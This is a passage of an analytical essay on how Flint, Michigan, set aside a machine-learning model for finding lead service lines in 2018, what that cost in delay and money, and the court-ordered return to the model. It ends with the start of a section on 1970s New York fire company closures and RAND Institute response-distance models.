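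Even with an equal number of addresses per zone, AECOM could have followed the model's ranking within each zone. It discarded the model instead. According to Water Online's *Flint Returns To Machine Learning Solution For Lead Line Replacement* (2019), it chose homes using active water accounts, maps and historic water cards.

The city's own estimates may have made setting the model aside look harmless. In November 2017, Bincsik thought that about 10,000 homes still had lead pipes. The following May, the city raised its estimate of the remaining hazardous lines to 14,000, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Flint Estimates 14,000 Lead Water Service Lines Still In The Ground*. By these estimates, if most of the lines served eligible homes, between half and almost three-quarters of the unchecked homes had one, and crews would find many wherever they dug. The groups suing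 the city feared that its count was too low and, in NRDC's *Flint Safe Water Case Back in Court*, questioned whether officials had relied on guesswork. Later digging showed that the city's estimate was far too high.

The city denied that it had stopped looking for lead. Replying to state lawyers who had accused the city of breaking the settlement, William Kim (2018), an assistant city attorney, wrote that the programme had selected areas to maximize the chance of finding hazardous lines, using historical records, the age of nearby water infrastructure and the researchers' preliminary information. His account is hard to reconcile with Wong's or with where the crews dug.

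### The end of hydrovac checks

The city suspended hydrovac checks on 22 June 2018, according to city attorney Angela Wheeler (2018). Crews had found lines that looked like copper near the curb but contained lead or galvanized steel further along, because somebody had replaced only part of the pipe. A hydrovac hole is 12 to 18 inches across and can miss a change in material. Mayor Karen Weaver told contractors to use backhoes to dig trenches of about ten feet instead.

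Weaver (2018) gave her reasons in a letter to the Michigan Department of Environmental Quality. The sides of a hydrovac hole often collapse and cover the pipe, water can hide it, and tree roots, sidewalks and driveways get in the way. Old lines don't always run straight. At one house, she wrote, only an open trench had exposed the splice.

Max Elisner, a plumber on the programme, said he had seen patched lines at least a dozen times, some with copper both at the curb and inside the home. Indoor checks could therefore miss some patched lines, and they were hard to arrange. After finding copper on both sides of the curb at 873 homes, inspectors attempted 536 indoor checks and completed 189.

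Weaver had good reason to distrust the department, which favoured hydrovacs. It had told Flint that the river water did not need corrosion treatment, and Wheeler pointed out that a federal inspector general had criticized that advice only weeks earlier. Weaver replied that the department had "led the City down this road once before".

Joe Parks, a project manager at Goyette, one of the city's contractors, agreed that ending the checks protected residents' health. His comments come from MLive articles that a blogger reposted in *I swear the State of Michigan is trying to put Flint back* (2018). By then, city officials were also warning that the hydrovac trucks' water jets and suction could break utility lines, although in February Bincsik had called hydrovacs the gentler method.

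The known splices were rare. Weaver listed six in her letter, and hydrovacs had found three of them. By mid-November, Kuhl (2018) put the total at seven in 8,420 excavations, or about one in 1,200. He added that a ten-foot trench would still miss a splice farther away, and that a hydrovac could dig a ten-foot trench too. In the City of Flint's *State Refuses to Uphold Terms of Settlement Agreement, Mayor Weaver Responds*, Weaver said hydrovacs had missed seven homes. Kim was more careful, writing that crews either had misidentified the seven lines or would have done so.

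The true number could be higher, because a splice that a hydrovac missed might never be found unless somebody dug there again. Even so, trenching every home was an expensive way to find splices. State officials put the average cost of a traditional excavation at $1,660, against $228 for a hydrovac check, according to Municipal Sewer & Water's *State seeks reason for hydroexcavation stoppage in Flint* (2018). If trenching finds one more hazardous line in every 1,200 homes, the extra $1,432 per home adds up to about $1.7 million for each such line. If hydrovacs missed one in every 100 homes, the cost would still be about $143,000 per line, enough to replace 28 known hazardous lines.

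The city could have kept using hydrovac trucks and dug trenches only at homes where a hydrovac check found copper but the risk score was high, since a hidden length of lead is presumably more likely there. Weaver's letter cited an American Water Works Association standard that recommends combining several methods, including hydrovac checks and predictive models.

### Every house on the block

Weaver also decided that crews should excavate every house in the areas they chose, including those the model scored low. She said residents had complained that crews did a neighbour's house and not theirs. Wong said the city "did not want to leave anybody behind". The eventual aim was to excavate at every active water account in Flint.

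Neighbouring homes could have very different scores. BlueConduit (2022), the company that Schwartz and Jacob Abernethy later founded to sell such predictions, published a map of scores from May 2018. It shows homes at 91 per cent next to and across the street from homes at 14 and 12 per cent. A crew that digs at one home at each of these scores should find 1.17 hazardous lines on average, a hit rate of 39 per cent. At least one of the two low-scoring homes will have a hazardous line about a quarter of the time, but there were much better places to dig.

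Residents had reason to want proof. Officials had dismissed their complaints about the water for well over a year, and in 2015 MLive reported that Flint had filed false reports about its lead testing (cited in Webb et al.). If the city had followed the model, it would have been asking residents to accept a computer's prediction that their pipes were probably safe. "The citizens are just not going to trust that," Wong said. Weaver later said the problem was distrust of the government more than of the model.

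Excavation also gives certainty to residents whose pipes turn out to be copper. A score of 12 per cent leaves a one-in-eight chance of a hazardous line, whereas Weaver said that full excavation gave residents a "100 percent guarantee". By the end of 2018, 18,786 households knew that their lines were safe, because crews had either found copper or replaced the line. The hit rate doesn't measure this benefit. Still, waiting is worse for residents with lead lines, who remain exposed to the hazard, than for those with copper, who lose only peace of mind.

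Some residents disagreed with the mayor. Concerned Pastors for Social Action, a local group that was suing the city alongside NRDC, wanted crews to focus on finding lead. In NRDC's *City Misleads Flint Residents*, Melissa Mays, a Flint resident and fellow plaintiff, asked why anyone should congratulate Weaver for digging 18,000 holes.

The settlement may have encouraged this way of counting. It originally required the city to excavate service lines at at least 18,000 homes, and excavations that found copper counted toward that total. NRDC maintained that the settlement also required the city to target the homes most likely to have hazardous lines.

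### What the crews found

By mid-December 2018, crews had explored 10,531 properties that year and found hazardous lines at 1,567, a hit rate of 15 per cent. This is usually compared with an earlier rate of 70 per cent, based on 6,228 hazardous lines at 8,833 homes. BlueConduit's summary of an *MLive* report gives the earlier figures for 2017 alone, but they are almost certainly totals for the whole programme up to the end of that year.

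Michigan Public reported in February 2018 that Flint had replaced more than 6,200 service lines since 2015, and the city gave a running total of 6,264 that April. Adding the 1,567 lines replaced in 2018 to the earlier 6,228 gives 7,795, which is consistent with the total of 8,029 by March 2019 in NRDC's *Flint Forever Changed the Way America Thinks About Drinking Water*.

BlueConduit's website makes the fall look larger by comparing a hit rate of about 80 per cent in 2016 and 2017 with 15 per cent in 2018. The 80 per cent appears to leave out the copper lines that hydrovacs found, while the 15 per cent counts every property explored. Estimates made during 2018 were somewhat higher, at 20 per cent in a state letter and 21 per cent in an analysis submitted to the court. Those two estimates don't quite match Webb and colleagues' finding that the rate was below 20 per cent in every month, but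 all the 2018 figures are far below 70 per cent.

From January to August, crews made 3,774 excavations, and the share that uncovered hazardous lines varied widely by ward. In the Second Ward, they dug at 1,220 homes and found hazardous lines at 46, or 4 per cent. In the Fifth Ward, where the model had predicted about 80 per cent, they dug at only 163 homes and found hazardous lines at 156, or 96 per cent.

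Flint has nine wards, so equal shares would have meant about 419 excavations in each. The Fifth Ward had the fewest of any, so a wish to treat the wards equally cannot explain the distribution. Moving 256 excavations from the Second Ward to the Fifth would have brought the Fifth up to an equal share and, at the model's predicted rate, uncovered nearly 200 more hazardous lines. Dimple Chaudhary, a lawyer for NRDC, complained that the city could not explain how it was choosing where to dig.

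Webb and colleagues made a similar comparison for voting precincts, using a model trained only on pre-2018 data. The first five rows below are the precincts with the most excavations in 2018, and the last five are those with the highest predicted hit rates.

| Precinct | Excavations in 2018 | Expected hit rate | Actual hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 417 | 14% | 0% |
| 10 | 346 | 20% | 3% |
| 48 | 318 | 35% | 35% |
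| 22 | 267 | 5% | 0% |
| 9 | 217 | 23% | 5% |
| 31 | 0 | 93% | n/a |
| 27 | 6 | 91% | 100% |
| 40 | 0 | 89% | n/a |
| 39 | 10 | 85% | 87% |
| 28 | 58 | 84% | 100% |

Crews dug 1,565 times in the five busiest precincts and 74 times in the five where the model expected the most lead. They never went to precincts 31 and 40. One of the entries for precinct 39 must be slightly wrong, because ten excavations cannot give a hit rate of 87 per cent.

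The model ranked these precincts well, but its scores were poorly calibrated. In the five busiest precincts, it predicted about 300 hazardous lines, and crews found about 130. Nearly all of those were in precinct 48. In the other four, the model predicted about 190 and crews found about 20. In the precincts at the top of its ranking, the scores were if anything too low. Flint's model pulled its estimates for precincts with little data towards the city-wide rate, which can easily produce this pattern. Anyone using the scores to forecast the year's finds would have expected too many hazardous lines in the outer areas, but would still have been right to send crews elsewhere first.

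### How much of the fall came from the override

Even a perfect ranking could not have kept the hit rate at 70 per cent over the 10,531 excavations of 2018, because too few hazardous lines were left. By October 2020, crews had found 9,736 hazardous lines in 26,106 excavations, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. Subtracting the totals for the end of 2017 leaves 3,508 hazardous lines in 17,273 excavations, or about 20 per cent. If crews had found all 3,508 in 2018, their hit rate that year would have been 33 per cent.

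Several of Route Fifty's explanations for the fall are therefore sound. McDaniel's crews had already worked through many of the areas with the most lead, and Flint had far fewer hazardous lines than the early estimates of 20,000 to 30,000. The city's estimate of 14,000 remaining lines in May 2018 was about four times too high, at least for the homes that crews went on to check. Schwartz also seems to have overestimated when he told the court that 4,964 to 6,119 homes still had hazardous lines, which is more than crews found in all the excavations from January 2018 to October 2020. His estimate may have included homes without active water accounts, which would explain part of the difference.

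The change in digging method explains little of the fall from 70 to 15 per cent, because both rates count homes explored by either method. It affected cost much more. The late handover and the delay in digitizing the records probably did some harm, but AECOM already had enough evidence to send more crews to the Fifth Ward.

The low base rate does not fully explain the poor results in 2018. Had crews chosen their 10,531 excavations at random from the homes that were eventually checked, they would have found about 2,140 hazardous lines, roughly 570 more than they did. Water Online reported that the analysis submitted to the court also concluded that the year's method was worse than picking homes at random. Besides losing the benefit of the model, AECOM and the city made choices that sent crews disproportionately to places with copper lines.

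The override's main effect was delay. At least 1,941 households had hazardous lines that crews did not find until after mid-December 2018. Route Fifty suggests that continuing the 2017 method might have removed nearly all the remaining lead during 2018. This is plausible, since crews had replaced more than 5,000 lines in 2017 and only about 3,500 were left to find, but it may be somewhat optimistic because crews still needed residents' consent and the model's scores were imperfect. The 1,941 figure is therefore closer to an upper limit than a best estimate of how many households the override kept waiting.

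Most of the published analysis of 2018 comes from people who built the model and later sold it. Webb and colleagues say the hit rate fell because the city and its contractor abandoned their method, and they say little about the shrinking number of hazardous lines. But they took the excavation results from public reports that the city had to file under the settlement, and the state's lawyers also concluded that the hit rate had collapsed. Of the figures in the analysis, the expected hit rates for each precinct depend most on the researchers' word.

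### What the low hit rate cost

Webb and colleagues calculate the cost of replacing one hazardous line from the hit rate, *r*. On average, crews make 1/*r* excavations for each hazardous line they find, of which 1/*r* − 1 find copper. If a replacement costs $5,000 and a needless excavation $3,000, the cost per replacement is:

5,000 + (1/*r* − 1) × 3,000 dollars

At a hit rate of 0.70, crews dig up 0.43 copper lines for every replacement, and the cost per replacement is about $6,300. At 0.15, they dig up 5.67 copper lines, and the cost is $22,000. The cost rises faster as the hit rate falls. Raising the hit rate from 0.15 to 0.20 would have saved $5,000 per replacement, whereas raising it from 0.70 to 0.75 saves less than $300.

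These results depend heavily on the price of a needless excavation. The researchers' 2018 paper used $2,500, but the state's average for a traditional excavation was $1,660. The last row of the table assumes that a hydrovac checks every home, at $228 each, and a crew then replaces only the hazardous lines.

| How crews identify copper lines | Cost per replacement at *r* = 0.70 | Cost per replacement at *r* = 0.15 |
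|---|---|---|
| Excavation at $3,000 | $6,286 | $22,000 |
| Excavation at $2,500 | $6,071 | $19,167 |
| Excavation at $1,660 | $5,711 | $14,407 |
| Hydrovac check at $228 | $5,326 | $6,520 |

With hydrovacs, the fall in the hit rate would have added about $1,200 to the cost of each replacement. With excavations at $3,000, it added nearly $16,000. Pavement and other obstacles would have narrowed that difference by causing some hydrovac checks to fail. If a quarter had failed and crews had then excavated at those homes, a replacement at a hit rate of 0.15 would have cost about $10,800, still less than half the $22,000 it cost with excavation at every home. Most of the extra cost therefore came from the combination of digging where there was little lead and using the expensive method there.

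Water Online puts the cost of reburying copper pipes at $19.4 million. Webb and colleagues mention a city projection of more than $20 million, so the lower figure may also be partly a forecast. At $5,000 each, $19.4 million would have paid for 3,880 replacements, more than the number of hazardous lines crews found between the end of 2017 and October 2020.

### The state threatens to stop paying

Michigan had agreed in the settlement to provide up to $97 million for the work. On 1 November 2018, the attorney general's office told Flint that the state would not reimburse the city until it dealt with two alleged violations: its method of excavation and its failure to look for hazardous lines. The office accused the city of making "a policy decision to stop prioritizing excavations" at homes where it expected to find lead or galvanized steel.

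Kim replied four days later that the settlement let the city choose how to excavate, and accused the state of holding the money hostage. Kuhl answered that the state only had to pay for exposing "several inches" of pipe in each direction, not for ten-foot trenches. He also denied that the state was trying to save money at Flint's expense, since any part of the $97 million left over would go to other uses in the city. This weakens Weaver's argument that the state was putting profit before people, because Flint stood to lose whatever it spent on unnecessary trenches.

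They also disagreed about the settlement's cost limit, an average of $5,000 per service line replacement. Kim interpreted this as an average per address and said the state had not shown that the city had exceeded it. Kuhl said the state couldn't calculate the average because Flint had not submitted its costs in an orderly way.

The choice of average matters because digging up a copper line costs less than replacing a lead one. On Webb and colleagues' prices, the average cost per address is $4,400 at a hit rate of 0.70 but $3,300 at 0.15. On Kim's reading, the city could therefore stay within the limit more easily by finding fewer hazardous lines, even as the cost of each replacement more than tripled. Weaver could say that the programme was "a year ahead of schedule and under budget" while most of its excavations were finding copper.

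Kuhl threatened to go to court if the city would not promptly discuss how to prioritize its excavations. By January 2019, the city, the state, NRDC and AECOM were negotiating a return to the model. The city renewed AECOM's contract for another $1.1 million, apparently on the understanding that the firm would use the researchers' predictions. At the council meeting on the renewal, resident Arthur Woodson objected that AECOM "should've been using the model" already.

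## Flint from 2019 to 2026: the court-ordered return to the model and the final count

Flint's critics had a legal way to make the city follow the model because they had already sued it. In January 2016, Concerned Pastors for Social Action, Melissa Mays, NRDC and the American Civil Liberties Union of Michigan sued the city and several state officials under the federal Safe Drinking Water Act for failing to control lead in the water and to test for it properly. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case history, *Concerned Pastors for Social Action v. Khouri*, the first judge stepped aside because he had worked in Flint for four weeks in 2014 and drunk the water. His successor, David Lawson, ordered the city and state in November 2016 to deliver bottled water to homes without filters. The city and state appealed, one of the appeal judges advised the two sides to "talk to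 each other", and they settled in March 2017.

The settlement works as a consent decree, an agreement that a judge can enforce like a court order. The plaintiffs could therefore ask Lawson to compel the city to act, and they eventually went back to him six times. The researchers never had that power, and Eric Schwartz could only email AECOM and hope for a reply. The city returned to the model by agreement, which Lawson then turned into an order.

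### A list to finish first

The parties filed their agreement on 12 February 2019, and Lawson adopted it on 26 March. It called for a list of the occupied homes that the model rated most likely to have hazardous lines. The city had to finish the list "before it conducts any excavations or service line replacements at any other addresses", according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. The agreement also provided for limited exceptions and monthly progress reports, according to an NRDC press release. The rule divided the remaining homes into two groups but set no order within either, so crews could presumably still plan a day's work around a few neighbouring streets.

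Published figures for the size of the list differ. It was "as many as 5,200" addresses in NRDC's February press release and about 4,500 by April, according to NRDC's *Settlement Agreement in Safe Water Lawsuit Amended to Improve Lead Pipe Removal* (2019). The court later referred to about 4,000. The list may have shrunk because crews had already dug at some addresses or because some homes turned out to be empty.

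Lexis Legal News' *Parties Modify $87M Lead Service Line Agreement for 9,036 Homes in Flint* (2019) gives a much larger number, 9,036. This is almost certainly the number of all eligible homes that crews had not yet checked. Subtracting the 8,833 homes checked by the end of 2017 and the 10,531 checked in 2018 from the 28,400 eligible homes leaves exactly 9,036. The list therefore covered about half of the remaining homes.

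### Results on and off the list

In 2019, crews found hazardous lines at 64 per cent of the homes they excavated on the list and at 3 per cent of those off it, according to BlueConduit, which sells the model and was summarizing an *MLive* report published later that year. The same summary gives a less favourable overall hit rate of 37 per cent, with 1,413 hazardous lines found at the 3,863 homes crews had checked in 2019.

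The gap between 64 and 3 per cent is good evidence that the model could rank homes. Selective labels were less of a problem than usual, because crews also dug at many homes the model had left off the list. Almost all of those had copper lines. The off-list homes where crews dug were not a random sample, though, and may have been mostly in districts where everybody expected copper.

The gap is a poor measure of how much the city improved. Dimple Chaudhary, NRDC's lawyer, described the hit rate as rising from 15 to 64 per cent, but the 15 per cent covers all the work of 2018 and the 64 per cent covers only homes on the list. Figures that NRDC took from city data for the first weeks of 2019 allow a fairer comparison:

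| Period | Homes checked | Hazardous lines | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, to mid-December | 10,531 | 1,567 | 15% |
| 1 January to 7 March 2019 | 1,239 | 263 | 21% |
| 8 March 2019 to the *MLive* report | 2,624 | 1,150 | 44% |
| *MLive* report to October 2020 | 1,802 | 288 | 16% |

The hit rate roughly doubled once the list was in force, then fell as crews finished checking the homes most likely to have hazardous lines. The rows don't add up exactly to the programme totals, because the city and its partners ended their 2018 counts on different dates. In a release, the City of Flint reported 11,657 homes checked and 1,738 hazardous lines for that year's work, also a hit rate of 15 per cent.

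The city did not follow the list strictly. The 2019 excavations had a hit rate of 64% at homes on the list, 3% at homes off it and 36.6% overall, which implies that about 55% of them were on the list, or roughly 2,130 homes, with 1,740 off it. If the same two rates applied before 8 March, about half of the off-list excavations had taken place by then, mostly before Lawson's order. The other 870 or so came later, when about half of the list was still unfinished.

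Those 870 excavations probably found about 26 hazardous lines. The same number of excavations at homes on the list would have found around 560, if the homes still waiting were like the ones crews had already reached. BlueConduit does not explain why the crews departed from the list, but some owners of the waiting homes may not have consented, which would have given crews a reason to work elsewhere.

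### Two neighbourhoods the city wanted to skip

By October 2020, crews had reached most eligible homes but almost none in University Park and Smith Village. Of the 180 homes there, the city planned to dig only at six it had identified, because the neighbourhoods dated from the 1990s or later. The plaintiffs objected and took the issue to Lawson in their fourth motion to enforce the settlement.

The city said its records showed that the houses in these neighbourhoods were new and had copper lines, so digging there would be futile. It also argued that both sides had made a factual mistake when they settled, because neither had known what the lines there were made of.

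The records were weaker than the city suggested. They included plans of what contractors intended to install in the public part of each line, but nothing about the private part, and whole streets were missing. For about two-thirds of the homes, a city spreadsheet gave the material of only half the line, and some entries were marked as assumed. In an email to the plaintiffs, the city's lawyer passed on an explanation that crews twenty years earlier had aimed "to get pipe in the ground, not create legal documents", and had sometimes worked before there were house numbers or even houses.

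The other evidence was mixed. The model predicted hazardous lines at 48 of the 180 addresses, or 27 per cent. Crews had already dug at eight homes in the two neighbourhoods and found three hazardous lines. But elsewhere in Flint they had dug at 100 homes that records dated to 2000 or later, and found lead at only two.

If the true rate in the two neighbourhoods had been 2 per cent, the chance of finding three or more hazardous lines in a random eight homes would have been about 1 in 2,400. The eight were probably not random, and the court noted that some houses in the area were older. The model's estimate of 48 may also be too high. In 2018 the model predicted about 190 hazardous lines in four outer precincts where crews then found about 20. By 2020 it used data from those excavations, but a true figure well below 48 would not be surprising.

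Lawson could rule without deciding who was right about the pipes. He found no shared mistake, because the plaintiffs had known the city's records were unreliable and had insisted on physical excavation for that reason. He wrote that a home's likelihood of having a hazardous line "addresses only the question of priority" and did not excuse the city from work it had promised. In the two neighbourhoods, he ordered excavations at every home whose residents agreed.

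His ruling separates using risk scores to decide where to go next from using them to decide when to stop. Stopping early saves money but leaves some defects in place permanently, and the settlement had ruled it out. The cost of continuing depends heavily on the inspection method. At a hit rate of 3 per cent, crews check about 33 homes for each hazardous line they find. At the state's 2018 prices, those checks cost about $55,000 by traditional excavation and $7,600 by hydrovac.

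University Park and Smith Village were the most direct test in Flint of officials' knowledge against the model, but no one seems to have published a count of what crews found there after the order. The case documents listed by NRDC include the city's spreadsheets of excavation results up to 2023, so someone could probably work out the count.

### Missed deadlines and the contempt finding

The remaining work took almost six years, mainly for reasons that had little to do with how homes were ranked. The original deadline was early 2020. After the pandemic interrupted the work, the parties moved the deadline to autumn 2020 and later to 30 September 2022. The city missed it each time.

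One obstacle was that contractors needed residents' permission to dig, however highly the model ranked their homes. Contractors had to visit each home at least twice, including once in the evening or at a weekend, and then write to residents they had not reached. In August 2020 the city listed about 800 homes as unresponsive, but it had visited 466 of them either only once or only during working hours.

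By September 2022, crews had excavated 27,428 lines, according to the State of Michigan's *Flint enters final phase of lead service line replacement* (2022). The city hired a contractor for $17.9 million, or about $11,200 an address, to deal with about 1,600 more. The state expected roughly 30 per cent of these to be hazardous, a far higher share than among the off-list homes of 2019.

In February 2023, Lawson set another deadline, 1 August, for a list that had grown to 31,578 eligible homes. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Fifth Motion to Enforce Settlement Agreement* (2023) explains that the city had struggled to keep track of its own work. For about 6,000 homes, it had no record from the time showing whether anyone had repaired the lawn, pavement or driveway after the digging. The city traced the gaps to decisions from 2017 through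 2019. Lawson blamed the city's "mismanagement of the service line replacement process".

That May, the plaintiffs asked the judge to hold the city in contempt for disobeying his orders. He did so on 12 March 2024. The *Order Granting in Part Plaintiffs’ Motion for Contempt*, from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, says the city wrongly told contractors not to approach homes without active water accounts, although many were eligible. In April 2023 the city found 673 addresses that it had left out by mistake. It also had to repeat at least 2,000 inspections of repaired properties because the first ones had not met the agreed criteria.

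Lawson refused the plaintiffs' request to fine the city $500 a day because of its finances, according to Bloomberg Law's *Flint Held in Contempt for Replacing Lead Pipes Too Slowly* (2024). He did not hold the mayor, Sheldon Neeley, in contempt, and the plaintiffs later recovered about $62,000 in legal fees and costs. By then only 30 pipe replacements were outstanding, Bridge Michigan reported, but almost 2,000 homes still had damaged property, according to NRDC's *City of Flint Held in Contempt*. The city's attorney, William Kim, said crews had completed work at 29,485 addresses and would go beyond the settlement's terms as long as funding lasted, according to KTVZ's *Flint, Michigan, held in contempt by federal judge for missing deadlines*.

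The state took over the remaining work in 2024 and in mid-2025 finished what the settlement required. Crews had checked about 28,000 pipes and replaced nearly 11,000, according to NRDC's *Concerned Pastors for Social Action v. Khouri*. The settlement did not cover vacant homes, and it let owners refuse, according to Inside Climate News' *Flint Completes Required Lead Pipe Replacements*. The city then replaced roughly 500 more lines.

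### The final count

On 31 July 2026, crews inspected the last line and cut off the water at the last property whose owner had refused an inspection. Michigan Public's *End of the Line* gives the final figures from the state's environment department, EGLE. Crews excavated about 31,930 addresses and replaced 11,600 hazardous lines. They cut and sealed off another 1,380 without replacing them, presumably in most cases because the building was empty. The lines at the other 18,950 addresses were copper throughout.

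If all the capped lines were hazardous, Flint had 12,980 hazardous lines, or 41 per cent of the addresses checked. The early estimate of 29,100 was more than twice that. In February 2018, the state concluded that the total was unlikely to exceed 18,000. The plaintiffs had challenged the state's methods, which assumed that the hit rate would keep falling, but its conclusion was right.

The final count also changes how accurate two estimates from 2018 appear. Crews had found 6,228 hazardous lines by the end of 2017, and another 6,752 remained. The city's May 2018 estimate of 14,000 was therefore about twice the actual number, rather than four times, once the homes that crews reached later are included. In October 2018, Schwartz told the court that 4,964 to 6,119 homes still had hazardous lines. In mid-December, 5,185 remained, so his range now looks about right for the city as a whole, although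 many of those lines were at homes that crews could not yet enter.

### What the 2018 override cost

The final count gives a new base rate for judging the 2018 excavations. Excluding the 8,833 homes checked by the end of 2017, the count covers 23,097 addresses, of which 6,752, or 29 per cent, had hazardous lines. In 2018, crews found hazardous lines at 15 per cent of the homes they excavated. On these figures, the city and AECOM would have found almost twice as many hazardous lines by choosing homes at random.

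That comparison is too harsh, because it assumes that crews could have dug at all 23,097 addresses in 2018. Many were vacant or commercial, had no active water account, or belonged to people who had not consented. These addresses were unusually likely to have lead. Crews reached 5,824 addresses after the court's count in October 2020, and 3,244 of them (56 per cent) had hazardous lines. Cheaper and older homes in Flint more often had lead, and they were probably also more likely to be vacant.

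A fairer base rate uses only homes that crews could have reached. The table applies three possible rates to the 10,531 excavations of 2018, which found 1,567 hazardous lines:

| Homes counted | Hazardous lines left after 2017 | Addresses left after 2017 | Base rate | Finds from random choice | Shortfall in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checked by October 2020 | 3,508 | 17,273 | 20% | 2,139 | 572 |
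| Covered by the settlement, 2025 | about 4,770 | about 19,170 | 25% | about 2,620 | about 1,050 |
| All addresses, 2026 | 6,752 | 23,097 | 29% | 3,079 | 1,512 |

The middle row uses NRDC's rounded totals. EPA's *Water Infrastructure Improvements for the Nation (WIIN) Act Project Summary* gives 29,777 lines excavated and 10,529 replaced with federal grant money and matching state funds, which would lower the base rate to about 21 per cent. The lowest of the three rates suits 2018 best, since residents of those homes had agreed to an excavation within two years or so.

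Crews would have found more hazardous lines by following the model's ranking than by choosing homes at random. If they had followed it for 10,531 excavations among the homes they reached by October 2020, they would have left the 6,742 lowest-scoring homes for later. If 3 per cent of those homes had hazardous lines, as at the off-list homes in 2019, crews would have missed about 200 and found about 3,300, which is a hit rate of 31 per cent and some 1,740 more finds than in 2018. This is a generous estimate, because the 2019 list drew on what crews had learned from the 2018 excavations, and because real crews cannot follow a ranking perfectly. The override therefore probably delayed the discovery of between 600 and 1,700 hazardous lines.

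Most of those households waited about a year longer than they needed to. Crews found 1,413 hazardous lines in 2019 and most of the others by October 2020. Work on the homes they reached after that was mostly delayed because crews lacked consent, no contractor had approached the household, or the city had not recognized the home as eligible. A better ranking in 2018 would not have solved those problems.

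The override wasted less money than one would expect from the 2018 hit rate. The settlement came to require an excavation at every eligible home, so crews would eventually have dug up the same copper lines in any order. One estimate put the cost of reburying copper pipes at $19.4 million, but the city would have had to spend most of that anyway. Ending the hydrovac checks, however, made each excavation more expensive regardless of the order. At the state's prices, digging trenches at all 8,964 homes where crews found copper in 2018 would have cost $12.8 million more than hydrovac checks. The actual extra cost was lower because hydrovacs did part of the work until June.

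Flint's loss was mainly delay only because the plaintiffs kept the city digging. If the city had stopped in late 2018, when crews passed the settlement's original total of 18,000 excavations, at least 1,941 eligible homes would still have had hazardous lines. If it had followed the model's ranking and stopped after the same number of excavations, it would have left perhaps 300 hazardous lines in the ground, assuming the 3 per cent rate held for the 10,400 remaining homes, and saved about $17 million on traditional excavations.

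### Lead exposure while households waited

Nobody appears to have measured how much lead the delayed households took in. The available evidence covers the water system as a whole, which has met the federal lead standard since July 2016, according to EGLE's *Governor Whitmer, Mayor Sheldon and state officials mark milestone* (2026). The standard requires action if the 90th percentile, the level that nine-tenths of samples do not exceed, is above 15 parts per billion. Flint's 90th percentile was 3 parts per billion in the first half of 2026.

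Flint's water testing was weakest in 2019 and early 2020, the period most relevant here. Federal rules required at least 60 samples every six months from the homes at highest risk, such as those with lead service lines. In the first half of 2019, the city collected 129 samples but could at first confirm that only 35 came from such homes. Their 90th percentile lead level was 3 parts per billion. After the city verified another 26 sites that September, the state recalculated it as 6. In each of the next two six-month periods, the city again fell short of 60 samples from high-risk homes.

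Even complete testing would not settle the question, because a system can meet the standard while up to a tenth of the sampled homes have lead levels well above it. Residents could get free filters, and the federal and state governments were still advising them to use filters in 2023, but no figures show how many of the delayed households did. Because Flint was using treated water from Lake Huron, their exposure was probably far lower than that of families with lead lines in 2014 and 2015. But it was avoidable, and scientists know of no safe level of lead.

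## Fire company closures in New York in the 1970s

The best-known earlier case of political influence over a city's model comes from New York, where the fire department closed or moved dozens of fire companies in the 1970s. A company is the crew of one fire engine or ladder truck. Analysts used the models to estimate how much longer firefighters would take to arrive if the city removed a company from a particular firehouse, not to choose sites to inspect. The evidence is much weaker than in Flint, which eventually dug up nearly every pipe, because nobody can find out which New York buildings would have survived if their local company had stayed.

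Critics say the city's models rested on wrong assumptions that made fire companies in poor districts look less necessary than they were. They also allege that officials overrode the models, keeping open companies selected for closure in politically influential neighbourhoods and closing companies in poorer ones instead. The two problems are independent, and a better model would have fixed only the first.

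The journalist Joe Flood made both accusations in his book *The Fires* (2010). Benjamin's *Why the Bronx burned (Joe Flood 2010)* (2019) reposts an article in which Flood summarized his case. Wolfe's *Instances of Errors, Misrepresentations, Speculation and Analytic Deficiencies* answers the book almost page by page. Wolfe is evidently the daughter of John O'Hagan, who became the department's chief in 1964 and its commissioner in 1973, so she is hardly neutral, but she cites many records from the time.

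### What the New York City-RAND Institute built

Mayor John Lindsay's administration set up the institute in 1968 with the RAND Corporation, a Californian research organization known for military analysis. Fire alarms had risen from 116,000 in 1963 to 227,000 in 1968, while the number of companies had hardly changed. *Improving Emergency Responsiveness with Management Science* (Green and Kolesar, 2004) reports that some companies answered more than 8,000 alarms a year. Peter Kolesar was one of the project's analysts, so the paper is partly an insider's history.

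The analysts first built a computer simulation of firefighting. Carter and Ignall designed it to compare policies for locating fire companies and sending them to alarms, because testing those policies on real fires would have been dangerous (*A Simulation Model of Fire Department Operations*, 1970).

The simulation helped to explain why adding a second fire company in the Bronx did not relieve the first as expected. In 1967 the department put Engine 85 in the firehouse of Engine 82, expecting to halve Engine 82's workload. The next year Engine 82 was still the busiest in the city, and Engine 85 was the second busiest. RAND reports quoted by Wolfe attribute this to the dispatching rules, which called for three engines at each alarm but let dispatchers send one if the others were out. The extra company mostly went to alarms that would otherwise have received fewer than three engines, often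 rubbish fires and false alarms. The department responded by reducing the number of companies it initially sent to some alarms. Flood thinks the analysts undervalued these second companies, which also fought real fires.

### The square-root rule

The analysts' most useful result was a simple formula. Kolesar and Blum (1973), in *Square Root Laws for Fire Engine Response Distances*, found that the average distance from the responding company to a fire is roughly:

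*k* × √(area ÷ number of available companies)

Here *k* is a constant that depends on the layout of streets and firehouses. To halve the average distance, a city needs four times as many available companies.

In this invented example, two districts cover eight square miles each, and *k* is 0.6 in both. District X has eight companies and District Y has four. The last row shows District X on a busy evening, when four of its companies are already at other fires.

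| District | Companies available | Average distance | Distance after closing one company | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, all companies free | 8 | 0.60 miles | 0.64 miles | 0.04 miles |
| Y, all companies free | 4 | 0.85 miles | 0.98 miles | 0.13 miles |
| X, four companies busy | 4 | 0.85 miles | 0.98 miles | 0.13 miles |

If every company is free, closing one in District X adds only a third as much travel distance as closing one in District Y, so an analyst looking for the least harmful cut would choose X. On a busy evening, closing a company in X no longer adds less distance, and the increase affects more fires because X has more of them. New York's densest coverage was often in poor districts with many fires, so it mattered a great deal whether the analysts excluded busy companies.

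### What the models left out

Flood says one of the models assumed companies were always in their firehouses, ready to respond. That was false in the Bronx, where, according to a 1974 RAND report, about half the companies were typically out at eight o'clock on a summer evening.

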